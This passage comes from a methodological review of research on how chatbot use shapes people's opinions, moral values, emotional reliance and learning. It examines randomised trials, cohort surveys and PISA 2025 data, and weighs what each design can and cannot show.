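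The weekly results are the most relevant to cumulative effects. Participants answered one of the questions about basic income every week, and the difference between the groups stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, with no clear rise. This counts against a rapid build-up but can't rule out a slow one, because each weekly estimate had a margin of error of roughly 0.035 SD, about as large as the final effect. Many participants also didn't encounter the topic until the last three weeks.

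If none of the effect faded and it kept growing at the same rate, 0.034 SD in eight weeks would become about 0.22 SD in a year. If it faded within days, it would stay near 0.03 SD for as long as the chatbot kept arguing. One later analysis hints at quick fading. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had talked about a relevant subject in the day before the final survey, 0.059 SD among those who had in the past week, and 0.034 SD overall. But people who discuss money on a given day may differ from everyone else, and the first two figures come from smaller groups. A follow-up survey of everyone four weeks later would have helped, but Velez and colleagues cancelled it because the effect was so small.

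The trial tested covert steering. It can't show what AI use itself does to people's opinions, because all three groups used AI. If chatting with an ordinary chatbot makes people warmer towards basic income, it did so in every group, and the effect cancelled out when the groups were compared. Measuring that effect would require a group without AI.

The trial also covered only one issue, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive information. They earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, so some probably used the chatbot more than they otherwise would have. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people's opinions are firmer. A company could try harder to persuade users, for example by training a model to do so instead of just instructing it, but it might lose customers. Even with the trial's mild instructions, people were slightly more likely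 to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

### Chatbots with moral principles

Many people have no settled view on basic income. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change something deeper, people's moral views. They programmed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules, which make some acts wrong whatever their results, and another to reason from consequences, so that the right act is the one with the best overall result.

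The experiment had three waves and 124 participants. People first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they were randomly assigned to one of the two chatbots, discussed each dilemma with it, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without AI.

Every dilemma asks whether a harmful act is acceptable. In ten of them, the harm brings about a greater good, and in the other ten it doesn't. A plain count of the harmful acts that someone accepts can't distinguish concern for good outcomes from indifference to harm, so Lyu and colleagues used an established method that separates the two. If r1 is the share of acts a person rejects when the harm isn't worth it, and r2 the share they reject when it is, then:

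outcome score U = r1 − r2

rule score D = r2/(1 − U)

The rule score (D) is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when their judgement isn't driven by outcomes. Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that aren't worth the harm and five of the ten that are has an outcome score (U) of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If a chatbot persuades them to accept two more of the acts that are worth the harm, only two of their 20 answers change, but U rises by half to 0.6 and D falls to 0.75.

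Just after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot were 0.90 SD higher on the rule score than the other group, and the other group was 0.98 SD higher on the outcome score. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73 SD, roughly 60% and 75% of their original size. If they kept shrinking at the same rates, about 35% and 55% would remain after four weeks, which is broadly in line with what Hackenburg and colleagues found for political opinions after a month.

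Lyu and colleagues found that the shift towards rules and the shift towards outcomes shrank by similar amounts (0.23 and 0.16 points on their scale), and only the larger fall was statistically significant. They suggest that the shift towards rules faded while the shift towards outcomes held steady, but this difference in significance doesn't establish that one fades faster than the other.

Everyone in this experiment talked to a chatbot, so the gaps measure how far apart the two chatbots pushed people, not where people would have ended up without AI. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included people who judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with them, people who used the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 SD higher on rules, and those who used the outcome-based one scored 0.67 SD higher on outcomes. The second experiment had no follow-up.

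Participants in the second experiment also rated 11 proposed laws that they hadn't discussed with the chatbot. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by raising people's rule scores, lowered their support for nearly all of these laws, including ones on abortion rights, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. They think people had become more reluctant to approve anything that might violate a moral value. But the estimate holds only if nothing else explains why people with higher rule scores supported the laws less. For example, people who had just rejected a series of harmful acts may simply have kept saying no.

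### Answers about dilemmas and changes in values

Because the shifts were still there after two weeks, Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the chatbots' principles rather than gone along with them. But the last test used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants could have remembered where a discussion ended up and repeated that answer. New dilemmas would have been a better test of whether their principles had changed.

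*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also used the same cases throughout. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. The chatbot argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness if it was below. Ratings moved in the chatbot's direction, and the shift was still present two weeks later.

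Choosing the direction from the first rating is risky, because unusually high or low ratings tend to move back towards the middle anyway. The comparison cases started near the middle on average, so they wouldn't show this effect. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled the effect out. Even so, "moral values" seems too strong a description. Participants' views of how much punishment the person deserved changed little and inconsistently. If people had come to care less about fairness, they would probably also have wanted the manager punished less.

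A change measured by a values questionnaire can be temporary. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything, while others read a fixed text written by AI. Right afterwards, those who had talked to a chatbot gave personal goals more weight relative to duties towards others than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 SD. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was close to zero.

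Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting priorities from the values that are active during a particular decision. On their account, the chatbot changed only the active values. A researcher who surveyed Ruth straight after a chatbot session could therefore mistake a temporary change for a lasting one. But if every session changes which values are active, it could affect each decision she makes with AI, even though her lasting priorities stay the same.

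Suppose Ruth uses a chatbot for a year and comes to support basic income. Several things could have changed, and a study would need different evidence for each.

| What may have changed | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Her values | Her views also change on issues she never discussed with the chatbot, such as sick pay, and she makes different choices when they cost her something |
| Her opinion of one policy | Her view of basic income changes, but her views on related issues don't |
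| Her knowledge | Her answers to factual questions change, and her support drops if she learns that the facts were wrong |
| Only her answers | The change disappears when she takes a survey that seems unconnected with the study |

A side experiment by Velez and colleagues shows why researchers should ask about facts separately. During the weeks of ordinary use, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted answers to five questions by 0.17 SD overall. People became less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and about 0.1 SD of that change remained eight weeks later. Their views on banning under-16s from social media barely changed at any point.

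These participants apparently changed their view of the evidence more than their view of what to do about it. The analysis wasn't planned, and by the final survey, nine weeks after the instructions ended, no detectable difference remained on any of the questions. But if the survey had covered only whether scientists agree, the change of opinion could have looked broader and more lasting than it was.

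Participants' wish to please researchers is easier to guard against. Williams-Ceci and colleagues hid the purpose of their survey among unrelated questions, and Velez and colleagues' covert design made it harder for participants to guess which answers the researchers wanted. But Lyu and colleagues' participants spent a whole session with a chatbot that kept appealing to the same principle, so they could easily have guessed the experiment's purpose.

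### Telling reflection from drift

Some changes of mind are improvements. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD on average. Most people would consider that a benefit. Ruth would also benefit if a chatbot corrected a mistaken belief she held about why customers exaggerate claims. A study that treated every departure from people's 2023 opinions as damage would wrongly count these improvements as harm.

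Researchers can check whether a change in factual beliefs has moved people closer to the truth, but they have no agreed standard for judging a change in values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that preferences change through learning and reflection, but also through drift. It argues that when a person's values change, there may be no sense in which the new ones are more informed or rational than the old. For example, someone who comes to care more about security than freedom has not necessarily made or corrected a mistake.

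Researchers can instead look at how the change came about. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that people have preferences about how their preferences are formed, and draws on the view that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Sharma and colleagues apply a similar idea in their study of Claude conversations. They don't count it as distortion if the AI helps someone put existing values into words, or if a moral view changes because the AI corrected a factual mistake. Their ratings rely on transcripts, but a long study could ask people directly.

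It could begin by asking Ruth which influences on her views she would accept. She might welcome arguments she hadn't considered but object to suggestions chosen to favour one side. At the end, the researchers could tell her how the chatbot had behaved, show her the best case for the other side, and ask whether she still held her new view. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study, an explanation afterwards didn't reverse the shift in people's views, but that doesn't prove they endorsed the shift on reflection. Most didn't believe the AI had influenced them, so they may have seen nothing to reconsider.

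In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, participants moved towards rules or outcomes depending on which chatbot they were randomly assigned. Some may have reflected carefully on arguments that were new to them, but they had heard only one side. As another test, the researchers could have had each group talk to the other chatbot two weeks later. If people were weighing the arguments, the order should matter little and the groups should end up with similar views. If they were drifting towards whatever they had heard last, the groups would swap positions.

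Similar final views wouldn't be conclusive, because two opposite influences could cancel out. Researchers should therefore also vary argument quality, giving some people strong arguments and others weak ones of the same length and tone. People who are reflecting should change their views more after strong arguments. If weak arguments changed people's views just as much, their own judgement would be playing little part in the change.

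## Does regular use make people more dependent on AI?

Suppose Ruth at first used a chatbot only to draft emails, and now she also asks it how to deal with her sister. Daily use may have made her more dependent on it, or she may have found that its advice is good, or she may have fallen out with the friend she used to ask. Her history doesn't show which of these explains the change, so several research teams have assigned people to use a chatbot repeatedly and measured how attached or reliant they became.

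Four of these trials are especially relevant. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), conducted with OpenAI, varied how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied how much the chatbot flattered people. Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* varied how much information the chatbot had about them.

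| What the trial varied | Groups | Assigned use | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode and topic | Nine: text, neutral voice or expressive voice, each with personal, non-personal or free topics | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | 2,539 enrolled, 981 analysed |
| Friendliness | Five levels, from cold and formal to very warm | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | 1,996 started, 1,820 finished |
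| Flattery | Flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI | A conversation every other day for three weeks | 1,364 took part |
| Personalisation | No personal information, memory of earlier chats, or a summary of a survey | 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days | 1,107 started, 999 finished |

All four teams assigned people at random, but that only supports conclusions about the thing they assigned.

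### When every group changes

In the DeepMind trial, people asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships. Their ratings of how close they felt to it rose by about 0.15 points per session, from roughly 3.9 on the first day to 4.5 on the fifth. Their ratings of its usefulness rose by nearly as much. The increase was similar in all three groups, so the researchers attribute it to repeated exposure to the AI.

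They may be right, but everyone in the trial used AI on all five days, so the rise over the week comes only from a before-and-after comparison.

By Friday, people also knew the questionnaire, had learned what sort of problem made for a good conversation, and may have felt less awkward telling researchers about their partners. The topics changed each day, from describing an ideal relationship to setting boundaries with someone. If most people took them in the same order, the later conversations may have felt closer because of their subject. Dropout can't explain the rise, because the researchers analysed only the people who finished all five sessions. But those people probably liked the chatbot more than the ones who left, so the rise may have been smaller among everyone who started.

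A group without AI would help, although people can't say how close they feel to a chatbot they have never used. The researchers could have asked a fourth group to write about the same topics in a diary for four days, fill in the questionnaires that still applied, and talk to the chatbot on the fifth day. If this group rated their closeness at 3.9, as everyone else did on the first day, the earlier conversations with AI would explain the rise. A rating of 4.5 would mean that familiarity with the study explained the rise, and a rating of 4.2 would mean that each explained about half of it.

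Some questions don't need a newcomer group because people can answer them at any time without using AI. For example, the researchers also asked how comfortable people felt seeking advice from friends and experts. They report that comfort fell in two of the groups but not in the one whose chatbot had a survey summary. At the end, that group was 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so that difference can be attributed to the type of personalisation. Whether AI caused the fall in the other two groups is unknown, since a week of thinking about relationship problems might make anyone warier of asking a friend.

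### Warmer and more flattering chatbots

Kirk and colleagues have stronger evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects attachment, because they compared groups that used different versions of it. They adjusted the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 by different amounts to make its replies colder or warmer. Warm versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. People with a warm version rated their sadness 6.0 points higher on a 100-point scale than people with a cold one. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance and 5.8 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. About 9% of participants dropped out, at similar rates in every group.

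Attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than the setting that produced the most attachment.

Everyone in the trial was supposed to use the chatbot equally often, and the "dose" in the paper is the chatbot's level of warmth. To study the amount of use, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later. People who had chatted for a month wanted AI companionship more than those who had chatted once, and their odds of spending extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot were twice as high. This comes close to testing the effect of regular use, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two experiments, and Kirk and colleagues don't treat the difference as causal.

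The month-long trial also provides some evidence that effects build up over time. Half the participants discussed their own emotional lives and half debated British politics. The emotional group scored 7.2 points higher on reliance in the first week and 10.1 points higher in the fourth. Participants getting used to the study can't easily explain the wider gap, because both groups were in it for equally long.

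The reliance score is harder to interpret. It combines wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having acted on its advice or used its information. Someone who has spent a month debating tax policy has received little advice to act on. The gap may therefore have widened because people gradually tried more of the chatbot's suggestions, rather than because they struggled to manage without it.

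Sadness about the conversations ending rose in every group, mostly in the last week, when the question referred to them ending for good rather than just for the weekend. Meanwhile, the warm versions' lead over the cold ones in engagement fell from 11 points at first to 4 by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues compare this combination to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They classed 23% of participants as showing this pattern, and estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would produce one extra case. Some of those cases are probably random error, because each person gave only four weekly ratings of sadness.

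Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how inclined they were to take personal problems to the AI and to close friends and family. People favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with flattering AI than with neutral AI (0.19 SD). Those who used flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 SD), though they spent as much time with other people as those who used neutral AI.

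The change in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a lasting early shift than an effect that accumulates, despite the phrase "over time" in the paper's title. Participants did feel increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks. This feeling grew faster with the flattering version, even though the system kept no memory of earlier conversations.

This is the only one of the four trials with a group that used no AI. But its headline results compare flattering AI with neutral AI, so they measure the effect of flattery. A neutral chatbot might also make people more willing to confide in AI, and this comparison would not detect that effect.

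### Who people want to confide in

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports whether people would choose a chatbot, a human or both for talking about personal issues. The data come from the same month-long trial of 981 people that Fang and colleagues described in 2025, so they add a different outcome but not independent evidence. Over the month, the share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Almost all of the change came from two of the three topic groups.

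| Assigned topics | Chose a chatbot, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The people who discussed non-personal topics also used ChatGPT every day for a month and answered the same surveys, but their preferences barely changed. Familiarity with the study or a month of news about AI should have affected them too, so the content of the conversations seems to matter.

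But the groups already differed before the trial, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen a chatbot. If the groups were about equal in size, random assignment would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred trials. The difference may have been due to chance, but it could also have come from excluding participants. The researchers dropped 1,558 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, including 644 who missed too many daily tasks, 535 without a first or last survey and 101 who used the chatbot too little.

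Suppose that people who hate confiding in a machine stopped chatting when assigned to discuss their feelings with ChatGPT, but continued when assigned to discuss the history of technology. The personal group would then have kept the people most open to AI, who may also have been the most ready to move further towards it. Shi and colleagues adjust for people's first answers, which helps, but two people with the same first answer can still differ in how open they are to changing it. A final survey of everyone assigned, including those who stopped chatting, would have allowed an intention-to-treat estimate.

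A shift of this size may not take a month. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to the stranger. Most of the change over 28 days could therefore have come from the first few conversations. Asking the question every week would have shown whether preferences kept moving.

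People can also come to prefer AI for personal matters without craving it. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, the personal group scored 0.06 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence than the group with free choice of topic, but it moved further than any other group towards choosing a chatbot. A study that measured only one of these outcomes would give a misleading picture of the other.

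### Why hours of use can mislead inside a trial

Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable. Each extra standard deviation of daily time went with 0.10 points more emotional dependence on the five-point scale. Although this finding comes from a randomised trial, it does not prove that heavier use causes dependence.

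However, the researchers randomly assigned only the mode and the topic, and participants chose how long to talk. They were asked for at least five minutes a day, with no upper limit, and average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. People who chose to talk for longer may already have been different, just as heavy users outside a trial are.

In a hypothetical group of 300 people, 100 are going through a breakup. They chat for ten minutes a day and end the month with a dependence score of 2.0. The other 200 chat for four minutes a day and score 1.4. If the breakup explains the whole difference in scores, the extra minutes don't increase dependence, yet dependence will appear to rise by 0.1 points for each additional minute of daily use. Random assignment puts similar numbers of people going through breakups in each group, but it doesn't make the heavy users within a group resemble the light ones.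 Growing dependence could also cause people to use the chatbot more.

Adjusting for people's earlier dependence scores only partly solves this, because those scores came from the end of the first week and a breakup can happen in the second. Everyone had also already used the chatbot for several days by then, so the scores include any dependence that developed in those days.

Time of use complicates even the comparison between text and voice, to which people were randomly assigned. After adjusting for time, people who used ChatGPT's expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than those who typed. But the voice also made people talk for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen typists, who may be more dependent because they are keener. To find the overall effect of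 voice, the researchers should compare everyone assigned to it with everyone assigned to text, however long they chatted.

To find out whether more use creates more dependence, a trial would have to assign how much people use AI, for example 5 minutes a day for some and 30 for others. It would also need a group that used no AI. Across the whole trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness fell slightly and people spent less time with others, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

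### One year later

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* follows people for much longer than these trials. Its participants had completed a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024. Researchers asked 89 of them to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for things like managing stress and talking through personal struggles, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot, but self-reported dependence didn't measurably increase in either group. A year later, 114 of the 149 people (77%) answered another survey.

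By then the two groups no longer differed detectably in dependence, problematic use or anything else the researchers compared. This is mildly reassuring about five weeks of emotional use. But with 69 people from one group and 45 from the other, the margin of error for each difference was nearly 0.4 SD, twice the size of the effects Ibrahim and colleagues found. The comparison group had also been free to use AI throughout, and both groups had since spent a year using it however they liked.

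People's reasons for using AI did predict problematic use, which the researchers define as use that is hard to control and interferes with other parts of life. People who said in 2024 that they used AI partly for company, or partly to escape their problems, scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later than those without such motives. Practical motives, such as finding information, also predicted higher scores. In the 2025 survey, problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI for emotional purposes (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44).

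Some of that stronger link probably comes from overlap between the questions. The measure of emotional use asks whether people turn to AI to manage their feelings, and the problematic-use scale covers turning to it for relief from anxiety or helplessness, so many people who agree with one will agree with the other. The researchers also measured problematic use only in 2025, so people with strong motives in 2024 may already have been using AI problematically then.

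The 35 people who didn't return make the result harder to interpret. They were younger and more impulsive than those who did, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned. Only seven of the 114 who returned (6%) scored above the middle of the problematic-use scale. If nine of the missing 35 had also scored above it, the figure for the whole group would be 16 out of 149, or 11%.

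Selective return could also distort the findings about what predicts problematic use. Age was the only personal characteristic that predicted it, with older people reporting more. If young people who were struggling with their AI use were the least likely to return, those who remained would report unusually few problems, and age would seem to matter more than it does. The measured link between motives and problematic use would be too weak if the missing people had strong motives and serious problems, and too strong if they had developed problems after starting with only mild curiosity. The researchers call their findings conservative, which is fair for how common problematic use was but less certain for what predicts it. People who returned and people who didn't had similar motives and dependence scores in 2024, which makes a large distortion somewhat less likely.

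### When reliance does harm

None of this would worry someone who thinks it is sensible to rely on a dependable tool. Ruth relies on her glasses every day and would be miserable without them, but nobody considers that a problem. *Early Signals* cites researchers who argue that heavy use of ChatGPT shouldn't count as an addiction without clear evidence of lost control, distress and damage to a person's life.

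This is a good objection to some of the measures. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a person who took the chatbot's advice on sleeping better, and then slept better, would score higher on reliance. Preferring to discuss personal problems with a chatbot could also be an improvement for someone who previously told nobody about them. The objection is weaker when the tool is less dependable than glasses. A chatbot can give bad advice that sounds sensible, and its maker can change its personality or withdraw it. People can also rely on a good tool more than they want to.

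A stronger sign of harm would be that people tried to cut down and couldn't. The trials provide little evidence on this. The problematic-use scale in *Early Signals* left out a question about failed attempts to cut down because it overlapped with another measure in the survey. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which may show attachment or only politeness. A better test would be to ask people to stop for two weeks and record whether they did. Lasting loss of unaided skill would also count as harm, at least if the person still needs the skill.

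Accepting bad answers would be another sign of dependence. After five days of using a chatbot, participants in the DeepMind trial had to suggest unusual uses for a household object, with help from an AI that offered some impossible ideas. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible ones. People with personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible ideas than other participants, which suggests that personalisation didn't make them less careful. Five days with any chatbot might have, but testing that would require a comparison group without AI.

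Reliance would also be harmful if it left people lonelier or unhappier. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm chatbots increased attachment but had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimate was 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a large average effect within a month is very unlikely in a general population. A few vulnerable people could still be seriously affected without noticeably changing the average. Social health didn't differ detectably either. People assigned to emotional conversations ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those assigned to politics. However, a comparison with the separate single-session experiment suggests that the political debates helped people slightly, rather than that the emotional conversations hurt them.

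The lower social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is the result that looks most like harm. The effect is small, and participants didn't see less of their friends, but three weeks may be too short for dissatisfaction to change how often people socialize. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel with her sister. A longer study could ask her how often the two of them speak. If the advice has helped them make up, she may depend on the chatbot more and be better off. She could get the same dependence score if she has stopped calling her sister and takes every grievance to the chatbot instead.

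## What can surveys of cohorts show?

Surveys can include far more people than trials, and participants use AI as they normally would. Some surveys report strong links between AI use and weaker thinking. Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), a survey of 666 people in Britain, found a correlation of −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities in spring 2025. Students whose routine AI use was one SD higher reported 0.66 SD less reflection on their own understanding, 0.41 SD less critical thinking, and 0.21 SD less need to understand why things work.

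These associations are much larger than most effects in the randomised trials. The most trustworthy of Liu and colleagues' experiments, for example, found a loss of 0.20 SD. Months of use could have a bigger effect than a few minutes, but something other than AI could also produce a large association. Both surveys also relied largely on people's own ratings of how they think. A student who feels guilty about using ChatGPT may describe herself as a lazier thinker than her work suggests.

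### Three explanations for one correlation

AI use may weaken thinking. For example, students who have a chatbot do their problem sets get less practice at noticing when something doesn't make sense, and after a year they may have stopped checking for this.

Alternatively, people who already think less carefully may use AI more. A student who never cared why a formula works loses little by asking a chatbot to apply it. Choudhuri and colleagues describe the need for understanding as a stable difference between people. If so, it is more likely to have influenced their recent use of AI than to have resulted from it.

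A third factor could also produce the correlation. In Gerlich's survey, the youngest participants used AI most and had the lowest critical thinking scores, but they might have scored lowest even without AI. Among the students Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed, enthusiasm for technology was strongly linked to AI use (about 0.66, on a measure similar to a correlation) and even more strongly to reflection (about 0.82). The researchers included enthusiasm as a predictor of AI use, but they would also have to include it as a predictor of reflection to remove its influence from the link between AI use and reflection.

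A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, even with more elaborate statistics. Gerlich proposes that AI use leads to cognitive offloading, which weakens critical thinking. In his data, AI use correlated with offloading at 0.72, and offloading correlated with critical thinking at −0.75. If AI use and critical thinking were connected only through offloading, their correlation would be 0.72 × −0.75 = −0.54. The opposite chain, in which poor critical thinkers offload more and therefore use more AI, would produce the same correlation.

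Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that the associations they found don't establish causation, and they recommend studies that follow students over time. Their suggestion that AI use and weak thinking reinforce each other in a "cognitive debt cycle" is therefore a hypothesis for such studies to test.

### What PISA found about AI use

PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, provides much better data because it tests 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics rather than relying on their opinions of their own ability. The OECD, which runs the programme, reports that 760,000 pupils from 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. These were the first PISA tests since chatbots became popular.

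Pupils also reported how often they used chatbots for four kinds of schoolwork. The table shows the average pattern across OECD countries, adjusted for family background. The pattern comes from the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, and the two scores come from The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

| Use of AI | Science scores |
|---|---|
| Drafting text for assignments | Non-users scored 509 and daily users 481 |
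| Summarising a set text or researching a new topic | Non-users did best. Among users, those who used AI monthly or weekly did better than those who used it daily or only once or twice a year |
| "To help me learn" | Weekly users did about as well as non-users. Daily and occasional users did worse |

PISA scores have an SD of about 100, so the gap of about 28 points for drafting is roughly 0.28 SD. The Star equates it with a year and a half of teaching, but the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* advises against using a single conversion for every country. Pupils gain about 28 points in science per year in Scotland and 14 in Serbia, so the same gap would be about one year of learning in Scotland and two in Serbia.

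Differences in family background don't explain why non-users did better. Pupils who didn't use AI for schoolwork tended to come from poorer families, which would normally lower their scores, so adjusting for background probably widens the gap. Advantaged pupils scored 85 points higher in science than disadvantaged ones. If daily users were more advantaged than non-users by a tenth of the difference between those two groups, their background alone would put them about 8 points ahead. A gap of 28 points after adjustment would then have been about 20 points before adjustment.

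A more serious problem is that PISA has no earlier test scores for its pupils. Two pupils from similar families can differ greatly in ability, and the one who finds essays harder has more reason to let a chatbot write them. In the commentary *PISA 2025*, the OECD's education director raises the possibility that struggling pupils rely on AI more (Schleicher, 2026).

The results for rare users suggest that pupils did differ in this way. Those who used AI to summarise texts only once or twice a year scored lower than those who never did. Such infrequent use can hardly have lowered their science scores, so they must have differed from non-users in some other way. They may have been weaker pupils to begin with, or have filled in the questionnaire carelessly. They also scored lower than weekly users, the opposite of what we would expect if more AI use simply meant more harm. Weekly users may have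 done better because they were keener, since they reported some of the highest motivation to learn.

The gap also varies between countries. In Canada and New Zealand, pupils who used AI to draft assignments at least fairly regularly scored 29 and 36 points lower than their peers, respectively. In Thailand and Macao, those who did so weekly or daily scored 24 and 21 points higher. AI might affect learning differently in these places, but a simpler explanation is that different kinds of pupils use it. The strongest pupils may have adopted it first in Thailand, while in New Zealand it may appeal most to those who are behind.

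Another comparison shows how easily the effect of pupils' backgrounds can be mistaken for the effect of a policy. Daily AI users scored 13 points higher if their teachers regularly asked them to assess information from AI, according to The Star. But advantaged pupils are more likely to get such lessons. Among pupils in general, the OECD found no average link between these lessons and science scores after adjusting for the backgrounds of pupils and their schools. The lessons may still be useful, but the 13-point gap is poor evidence that they are.

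### Did chatbots cause the fall in reading?

Average reading scores in OECD countries have been falling since about 2012, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary*. Combining the OECD's figures gives a fall of roughly 3 points from 2015 to 2018, 11 points from 2018 to 2022, and 14 points from 2022 to 2025. Pupils took up chatbots during almost exactly the last of these periods, after the decline had begun.

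The fall has therefore sped up. If scores had kept dropping at the pace of 2018 to 2022, they would have fallen about 8 points by 2025 instead of 14. This doesn't show that AI caused the other 6 points, because nobody knows how scores would have changed without it. They might have recovered after the pandemic, in which case AI could have lowered them by more than 6 points. They might also have fallen just as fast for other reasons.

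Some of those reasons predate chatbots. Schleicher compares PISA with PIRLS, a reading test for children of about nine or ten, and finds that most of the falls in PISA followed earlier falls in PIRLS. He uses the PIRLS tests from 2016 and 2021, so those children had fallen behind before ChatGPT existed. School closures aren't a simple explanation either. Sweden kept its schools open in early 2020 and its reading score still fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025, while Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks and its score didn't change significantly.

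Pupils who took the 2025 test also reported putting in less effort than earlier pupils did, and more of them gave fast, wrong answers. Some of the decline may therefore reflect less willingness to read carefully for a test that doesn't count towards a grade. Chatbots could have contributed to that, but so could phones and social media.

Advantaged pupils, who tend to use AI more, lost 8 points in science between 2022 and 2025, while disadvantaged pupils gained 5. This pattern fits the idea that AI did harm, but disadvantaged pupils may have had more lost learning to recover after the pandemic.

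The average science score is hard to reconcile with a large harmful effect. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports a gap of around 20 points between pupils who use AI for specific schoolwork tasks and those who don't. If AI caused the whole gap and three-quarters of pupils used it for such tasks, the average score would be 15 points lower than it would have been without AI. The average fell by only 3 points after 2022, a change that was not statistically significant. Something else would have had to raise science scores by about 12 points in three years, while reading and mathematics scores were falling. That is possible, but it seems more likely that much of the 20-point gap existed before pupils started using AI.

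### A generation or a moment?

PISA is a repeated cross-section, meaning it tests a new sample of 15-year-olds each time. A fall in scores could therefore be a period effect, a change in everyone living through the same years. For example, people of all ages may be less willing to read a long text in 2025 because a chatbot can summarise it. Or it could be a cohort effect, a lasting difference between generations. Children born in 2009 may read less well for the rest of their lives because they had chatbots before they learned to summarise a text themselves.

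A period effect might disappear if people changed their habits, whereas a cohort effect might require teaching people something they had missed.

PISA can't distinguish between these two effects because of a simple identity:

cohort = period − age

Here cohort means year of birth and period means year of the test. PISA tests pupils of the same age each time, so pupils tested in different years were also born in different years. Those tested in 2022 were born in about 2006, and those tested in 2025 were born in about 2009. Any difference between the two groups could therefore be due to cohort, period or both.

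Testing other ages in the same years would help distinguish a period effect from a cohort effect. If 30-year-olds' reading had also dropped between 2022 and 2025, a period effect would be more likely. If only teenagers' reading had dropped, the cause could be a cohort effect or something in those years that affected teenagers more than adults.

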